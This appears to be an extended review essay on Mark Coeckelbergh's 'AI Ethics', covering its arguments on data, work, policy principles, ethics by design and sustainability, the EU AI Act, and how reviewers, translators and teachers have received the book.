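In chapter 7, Coeckelbergh argues that people have a right to know what happens to their data, to see them and to object. A social scientist running a survey can respect this fairly easily, but many companies collect data in one setting and use them in another without telling anyone. Social media users also work for nothing, since the companies profit from their posts and clicks, and Coeckelbergh extends the charge of exploitation to the people who build the hardware and train the algorithms. In the second half of chapter 9, he asks what happens if machines take over much of the paid work. Koniar finds him sympathetic to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they have a job, and to paying people for work such as caring for others. Coeckelbergh distrusts promises of a leisure society, because waves of automation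 since the nineteenth century have not produced one. Santoni de Sio would go further and have the public govern the change democratically, instead of following the usual approach of accepting it as fate and softening the effects. A basic income would replace a wage, but many people also get company and a sense of purpose from their jobs, which is why the chapter discusses work together with the meaning of life.

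### Principles that everyone can sign

Chapter 10 surveys what Coeckelbergh calls an "avalanche of initiatives and policy documents". They come from governments, including those of the United States, France, Austria and China; from companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM; and from universities such as Montreal and Stanford. He also covers the engineers' association IEEE and the campaign to ban killer robots. He finds the policies "remarkably similar". Their recurring requirements are that AI respect human rights and privacy, avoid unfair discrimination and be transparent, and that somebody be accountable for it.

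The European Commission's expert group, on which Coeckelbergh sat, published a set of guidelines in 2019. In an article that year, he writes that the document goes further towards practice than any other he had read. His membership gives him inside knowledge, but it also means he is not a neutral judge. He does criticise some of the group's choices. For example, the group turned explainability into traceability, and he points out that working out what traceability requires is itself a research question.

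Santoni de Sio isn't surprised that the documents agree, because people disagree only when they interpret the principles. Coeckelbergh treats the growing support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons as a rare success. Santoni de Sio replies that this success may be an illusion as long as nobody agrees on what "full autonomy" means. If a soldier has two seconds to approve a target the computer has picked, one government can call the weapon fully autonomous and another can deny it, and both can support the ban.

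### Building ethics in

Chapter 11 discusses ways to close this gap. The main proposal is ethics by design, in which engineers consider values while developing a system. One example is an "ethical black box", a recorder like the one in an aircraft, which would store a robot's sensor data and internal states so that investigators could find out what went wrong.

Coeckelbergh acknowledges difficulties with ethics by design. Developers can't foresee every effect of a technology at an early stage. People know some of their values only in practice, as a good nurse knows when to leave a patient alone, and would struggle to write them down for a programmer. Ethics by design also assumes that somebody will build the system. Coeckelbergh wants the option of not building it, and thinks that without this option responsible innovation "remains a fig leaf for doing business as usual".

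Coeckelbergh also wants people affected by a technology to take part in its development, instead of receiving principles from above. For example, an office planning to use a risk score would consult defendants and their lawyers before buying it. But consultation has little effect if the company has already decided, and Coeckelbergh admits that a handful of companies seem to decide the future of AI.

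Policy usually sets limits, and Coeckelbergh adds what he calls positive ethics, which offers "a vision of the good life and the good society". A rule might forbid a care home to leave its residents alone all day with a talking robot. With positive ethics, policymakers would first ask what makes old age go well, and then what machines could contribute. He acknowledges that liberal democracies normally leave questions about the good life to individuals, and he credits this restraint with stopping some kinds of wars. Still, he thinks it would be irresponsible to keep these questions out of AI policy.

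Chapter 9 names two obstacles to a positive ethics, the speed of technological change and disagreement about what a good life is. The disagreement seems to me harder to overcome, because a government that writes one vision of the good life into policy imposes it on people who reject it. In the Social Trends Institute interview *AI Ethics for Real Scenarios Leave Sci Fi for the Movies*, Coeckelbergh opposes using technology to influence people subconsciously, even towards greener lives, because doing so treats them as things. Supporters of a positive ethics would therefore have to persuade people in open debate, but what they would argue for remains vague.

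### What binding law has changed

When Coeckelbergh wrote, most of these documents were not legally binding. In 2024 the European Union adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act. The preamble refers to the expert group's principles, and the articles turn several of them into legal duties. The Act bans some uses of AI, including predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A system like COMPAS, which also uses a person's criminal record, would probably count as "high-risk". Its provider would have to examine the training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight, and people affected by a decision could ask for an explanation.

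Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had its own powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can evaluate them, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). These powers would do little to help a defendant with a bad risk score, because national authorities oversee most high-risk systems.

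The Act largely answers the fear that ethics would be a fig leaf, because a fine of that size is harder for a company to ignore than a principle. But it doesn't settle how to apply the principles. It requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but doesn't specify whether a score should have equal predictive value or equal error rates, and the example above shows that a score generally can't have both. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the main high-risk rules from August 2026, in many cases to as late as December 2027, partly because the standards weren't ready. Much of the work that Coeckelbergh asked for now falls to standards committees. Large companies can afford to send experts to these committees, but people with bad scores usually can't, so his argument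 for participation applies there too.

### Who owns the technology

Critics of the book's politics think Coeckelbergh notices corporate power without explaining it. Santoni de Sio argues that he should have asked in chapter 7 where companies like Google and Facebook get their power. Santoni de Sio's own answer is that they design and control, often as monopolies, the infrastructure that everyone's data pass through. Koniar observes that Coeckelbergh discusses concentrated power in several chapters but makes no concrete proposals. Lyra reports that Coeckelbergh wants the state to step in, and wonders whether states are still independent enough to do it.

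In another review, titled *Etika umělé inteligence*, the Czech philosopher Břetislav Horyna (2023) goes further and complains that the political economy of AI goes entirely unnoticed. He would have liked to read how AI creates surplus value and where the rare minerals it depends on come from, since people already fight wars over them. "Entirely" is too strong, because the book discusses unpaid users, exploited hardware workers and the owners of intelligent machines growing rich. But it treats these as separate complaints and doesn't explain how the business works or why a company would find it hard to behave differently. Mühlhoff makes a similar charge against AI ethics in general. He argues that AI ethics, when done as applied ethics, largely ignores power, and that lists of principles are ineffective against companies whose products rely on the daily behaviour of billions of users.

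Coeckelbergh took up much of this himself in *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022). Uzuegbunam's (2024) review of the same title describes chapters on freedom, inequality and bias, democracy, power, and the political standing of nonhumans. The chapter on power draws on Marx and Foucault. It covers how platforms manipulate what users do and how their feeds more slowly shape the way users see themselves. The later book therefore answers the complaint that Coeckelbergh neglects power, at least in its analysis. It does less to answer Koniar's complaint, because Uzuegbunam also asks for concrete recommendations.

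### Climate, priorities and the car in space

In chapter 12, "It's the Climate, Stupid!", Coeckelbergh asks whether AI deserves so much attention when some people struggle to get fresh water while others worry about their privacy online. He goes through the problems on the United Nations' 2015 agenda, including war, poverty and climate change, and replies that AI affects them. It can help to predict weather and manage energy use, but data centres consume a lot of electricity, and careless development could widen the gap between rich and poor. This is a good reason to keep AI on the agenda, though it only covers the parts of AI ethics that relate to those problems. Lyra finds it curious that Coeckelbergh overlooks another reason, which is that social media algorithms now influence what people consider important and whether they believe in climate change.

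In this chapter, Coeckelbergh also doubts that AI policy should be "human-centric", as many guidelines recommend, when other living beings have so much at stake. He uses the term Anthropocene for the idea that humanity has become a geological force, and warns against handing the management of the planet to an AI, which would be authoritarian and would continue the human domination of the Earth that caused these problems. He calls the belief that technology alone can solve them techno-solutionism.

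Coeckelbergh also criticises space colonisation, which he associates with Elon Musk. He objects that it takes huge investments and does little for people on Earth, and he sees in it the same wish for escape that he found in transhumanism. The argument works better against moving to Mars than against rockets in general, because rockets launch the satellites that climate scientists depend on.

Coeckelbergh's alternative is sustainable AI, which Horyna paraphrases as AI that makes a sustainable way of life possible, contributes to it, and doesn't destroy the Earth's ecosystems. Horyna finds this definition close to a tautology, and he is right about the first two parts, which use "sustainable" to explain itself. The part about ecosystems isn't circular, but it sets a low bar, since hardly any single program destroys an ecosystem. A useful definition would have to include quantities, such as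 the electricity, water and minerals a system uses over its lifetime and the amounts it saves elsewhere. If a program reduces the energy a city uses for heating but runs in a data centre powered by coal, we can't tell from Coeckelbergh's definition whether it is sustainable. Meter readings from the city and the data centre would at least give us a start.

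## How reviewers and teachers have received the book

At least eleven scholars reviewed *AI Ethics* between 2020 and 2025. J.-C. Pöder reviewed it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2020, and Koniar's review came late in the period. Seven of the eleven wrote in Spanish, Portuguese, Czech or Slovak, and six of those seven reviewed a translation. Most recommend the book, but they disagree about whether Coeckelbergh takes a position in it.

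Some reviewers had ties to Coeckelbergh. Lyra was one of the four translators of the Brazilian edition. Koniar's review appeared in the journal of the Czech Academy's Institute of Philosophy. The institute published the Czech translation, and Koniar mentions that Coeckelbergh has also worked there since 2023. Horyna belongs to the Slovak institute where Coeckelbergh once gave a lecture. These ties don't seem to have made the reviews much more favorable, since Horyna and Koniar are among the most critical reviewers.

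### As an introduction

On his website, Coeckelbergh quotes a 2021 review by Ronald Leenes, who calls the book "a balanced overview of many topics" and credits him with explaining the core ideas to non-experts. Authors tend to quote favorable reviews, but other reviewers agree with this one. Couceiro Monteagudo (2023), in *Ética de la inteligencia artificial*, praises the accessible language and finds the twelve short chapters clear and quick to read. Kaufman (2023), in *Resenha de Ética na inteligência artificial, de Mark Coeckelbergh*, thinks the book may be his most effective contribution. His other works include a book that uses fiction to discuss climate policy, a book on self-improvement, and an article on whether machines can make art.

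Santoni de Sio prefers the first half of the book to the second. He calls the philosophical opening "a pleasure to read", but finds the chapters on present-day problems (7 to 9) "a bit compressed" and their arrangement sometimes disorienting. Chapter 7 alone covers privacy, manipulation, vulnerable users, fake news, totalitarianism, personal relationships, safety and security. He wanted a proper discussion of how to redefine privacy in the age of big data, and expected some mention of Michel Foucault's use of the panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching them.

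Koniar also considers the opening chapters the most interesting philosophically. This is awkward because those chapters are partly about superintelligence, and Coeckelbergh asks readers to turn from that subject to the AI around them. Couceiro Monteagudo names superintelligence and transhumanism as two of the book's most recurrent themes, an impression that a reader who stopped after chapter 4 could easily share.

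Reviewers disagree about the scholarship too. Kaufman complains that the authors cited do not properly support some of the references, which weakens the arguments built on them. She gives no example, so this criticism is hard to assess. Lyra finds the book well documented and its notes useful.

### Survey or argument

Horyna criticizes the book for giving an overview instead of the analysis he wanted. He complains that Coeckelbergh briefly mentions as many contributors to the debate as he can, and usually hints at a line of reasoning without developing it. Horyna regards the result as a detailed anthology of questions and opinions. Coeckelbergh presents much of the material in opposed pairs, such as Enlightenment and Romanticism, or transhumanism and posthumanism, and Horyna finds that the exposition mostly sets one view against another.

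His best example is that Coeckelbergh keeps asking whether AI is "just" a machine but never explains what a machine is. The omission matters because if a machine is anything that runs on physical causes, people may be machines too, and calling AI "just" a machine wouldn't distinguish it from us. If a machine is instead a tool made for a purpose, a chess program is clearly one, but we would need a further argument to draw conclusions about its moral status.

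Horyna is less fair about the familiar dilemma of a self-driving car that must kill either a child or its driver. He calls such cases a caricature of philosophy. But Coeckelbergh himself says, in a passage that a student copied into *Excerpts from Coeckelbergh on Ai Ethics*, that one may question whether trolley dilemmas capture anything central to moral life.

Koniar says the book asks so many unanswered questions that it can frustrate readers after a while, though he concedes that many of them have no clear answer at present, or none that experts agree on. He also finds that the same topics return in different chapters, which can be confusing. Lyra minds the questions less, because he thinks most of them serve to guide the reader and only some are truly open.

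Koniar's concession is right about general AI, where Coeckelbergh could have given a firm answer only by pretending to know. It is a weaker excuse on policy because, although people also disagree about what to do with the power of large technology companies, an author can make a proposal and let readers reject it.

According to Kaufman, Coeckelbergh takes no explicit position on general AI or on the moral status of AI. The second claim goes too far, since she herself reports his view that machines are not moral agents. He leaves open whether people might one day owe something to an AI.

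Rojas Cortés (2021), in *AI Ethics de Mark Coeckelbergh*, reads the book in nearly the opposite way. He says it has both a descriptive and a prescriptive aim. He describes Coeckelbergh's answer to the problems, which is to legislate, as categorical, but in the next sentence he softens that answer to advising legislators.

The text supports only the softer version. In chapter 10, as Lyra summarises it, legislation is one of several possible measures, along with technical measures, education, standards and codes of ethics. Coeckelbergh also wants policymakers to ask why, when, how much and by whom something should be done, which does not read like a call for a particular law. Rojas Cortés is also a little careless in explaining an "AI winter" as indiscriminate use of the technology. The term normally means a period when funding and interest collapse after disappointed hopes. He may have confused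 the two because Coeckelbergh discusses that risk next to the danger of using AI thoughtlessly.

The most accurate description comes from Massaguer Gómez (2022), in *Retos y desafíos éticos ante la inteligencia artificial*. He quotes Coeckelbergh's stated aim of giving the reader a good overview of the ethical problems, and observes that chapters 7 to 9 are mainly descriptive, with some of the author's opinions, while the last three chapters make proposals. He thinks the main proposal concerns method: ethicists should include everyone a technology affects, consider other living things, and build their vision of the future from aspirations rather than prohibitions. One could add that chapter 2 also makes an argument, about where AI ethics should begin, and that chapter 8 defends a view about who is owed an explanation. So the book argues near the beginning and at the end, and the chapters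 in between, where Horyna's complaint fits best, are a survey with some opinions.

The book is vague about how to carry out its proposals. Coeckelbergh suggests, for instance, that people construct scenarios of future ethical conflicts to prevent harm. Massaguer Gómez finds this too theoretical, since such scenarios are limited by what we can imagine. Lyra notices the same gap and says that Coeckelbergh refers readers to an article by Wessel Reijers and colleagues instead of outlining the process.

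Massaguer Gómez would rather have new technologies tested before companies may sell them, as medicines are. He takes the idea from John Danaher, who suggested it for sex robots. A limited group would try them, researchers would collect information, and lawmakers could then act on it. Companies would object to the delay, but Massaguer Gómez puts the common interest above their profits. He also considers the objection that China or Russia would get ahead, and replies that an act doesn't become right because somebody else does it.

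That reply is a bit hasty, because a rival's actions can change what one's own restraint achieves. A small trial would also miss effects that appear only when millions of people use a product, as with a social media feed. Still, a regulator could order a trial, and a page on the idea would have been a good addition to chapter 11.

### A book from before ChatGPT

In his 2024 review, Lyra notes that the book doesn't cover generative AI, including the ethics of using it in research and academic writing. He still recommends the book as a broad introduction, and sees the gap more as a sign of how fast the technology moved than as a fault. As the book's translator he has an interest in defending it, but his argument is reasonable, since nobody could have described ChatGPT in early 2020.

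The preface to the Brazilian edition, which ChatGPT wrote, is a good test of the book. Chapter 8 makes it easy to see that Coeckelbergh is responsible for the preface because he approved it. The chapter is less helpful on whether a text that students have approved but not written counts as their own work, a question they now face every week.

Penguin's Australian sales page now presents the book as a "necessary read for our ChatGPT era". The older description below that line, which begins with Google's search engine, Facebook's advertising, Alexa and Siri, is a better guide to the contents. A reader in December 2026 will find nothing in the book on chatbots that invent their sources, the use of artists' work to train image generators, or AI agents that work for hours unattended. The chapters on bias and responsibility have dated less, since courts and employers still use the kind of scores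 they discuss.

### Translations

Coeckelbergh's website lists ten translations. The Japanese appeared in 2020, the Chinese, Finnish and Spanish in 2021, the Dutch in 2022, the Czech in 2023 and the Persian in 2024. He also dates the Brazilian translation to 2024, but Lyra and Kaufman both give 2023. The site still lists the Turkish and Arabic versions as forthcoming, though Arab World Books offers the Arabic as a free e-book, produced by MIT and the publisher Hindawi. Ten is a large number for an introduction to a philosophical subject. The translations show that publishers in many countries expected readers, but they don't show whether teachers assign the book.

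### In the classroom

There is little evidence that teachers assign the book. The clearest example is the student's page of excerpts, which belongs to a digital ethics portfolio with the course code DIGC3600. The student doesn't name the university or the year, and the page doesn't show which chapters, if any, the teacher assigned. The excerpts come from the earlier chapters, on Frankenstein, moral agency, algorithms and machine learning. This limited evidence suggests that the student used the book as an introduction to the technology and the ideas around it, rather than for its chapters on privacy, bias or policy.

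*Ethical AI and Librarianship*, a resource guide available to librarians at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, recommends the book for a "General" audience in an entry dated May 2025. The listing does not show that the book is assigned reading.

Some teachers build AI ethics courses around other texts. Sorgner (2026) assigns *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* and *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a spring course at John Cabot University. Daniel Estrada's fall 2023 AI Ethics syllabus at the New Jersey Institute of Technology relies on articles and chapters from many books, and the readings for the first nine lessons don't include Coeckelbergh's. Any figure for the book's adoption would be a guess, because two courses are a very small sample and many universities keep their syllabuses behind a login. The book may be used in far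 more classrooms than public syllabuses show.

The book seems well suited to a course. The paperback has 248 pages, and the chapters are short. According to Penguin Random House's table of contents, chapter 3 takes up only sixteen pages, so a class could discuss it in one meeting. Lyra mentions a glossary, an index and suggestions for further reading, and says that each chapter makes sense by itself. Koniar complains about repetition, which affects someone reading from cover to cover, but it gives a student assigned only chapter 8 the background they need. The questions the book leaves unanswered are also less of a problem in a seminar, where the class can try to answer them.

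The philosopher Paula Boddington told Warburton, in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence Books*, that her *AI Ethics: A Textbook* (2023) grew out of a master's course. It has exercises, including some for a whole class, summarises each section, and explains what ethics is to students from computing or engineering. A teacher who chose Coeckelbergh's book over a purpose-built textbook like this would have to supply most of that material. Goglin's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviews Coeckelbergh alongside two books with more practical aims: Reid Blackman's *Ethical Machines*, a guide from a business publisher, and a short volume of case studies by Bernd Stahl, Doris Schroeder and Rowena Rodrigues. Blackman is probably the better choice for a manager who needs a procedure quickly, and Coeckelbergh for a student who wonders why the procedure should matter.

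Readers can fill some of the book's gaps with three newer books that Boddington recommends in the same interview. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth's *The Ethical Algorithm* uses diagrams and examples to explain how one kind of fairness can conflict with another, which would help with chapter 9. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* covers mines, data centres and badly paid workers, much of what Horyna finds missing. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell addresses the control problem by proposing that AI systems stay unsure of what people prefer and keep checking with them. Boddington disagrees with some of Russell's philosophy but recommends the book partly for that reason, since working out why one disagrees is good practice.

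A course that covers language models needs separate readings on them. Estrada assigns *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the risks of large language models, and then has students examine a popular system, probably ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E. One group decides what to look for and another runs the tests. Together they assess the system's social effects, chart the ways it could fail and write a report. Coeckelbergh's discussion of responsibility would give students good questions for such a project, but the book doesn't provide a method for carrying it out.

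The course *02.143HT Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* at the Singapore University of Technology and Design covers deepfakes, language models and relationships between people and AI. It also introduces basic logic and two ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties. The course ends with the question of whether an AI could ever have moral rights, for which Coeckelbergh's fourth chapter would be suitable reading. Students who want opposing arguments at greater length could read a 2026 anthology edited by Sven Nyholm, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and John Zerilli. The review *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends the anthology for classroom use. The anthology has 29 contributions and 496 pages, twice as many pages as Coeckelbergh's book, so most teachers would have to choose a few chapters.
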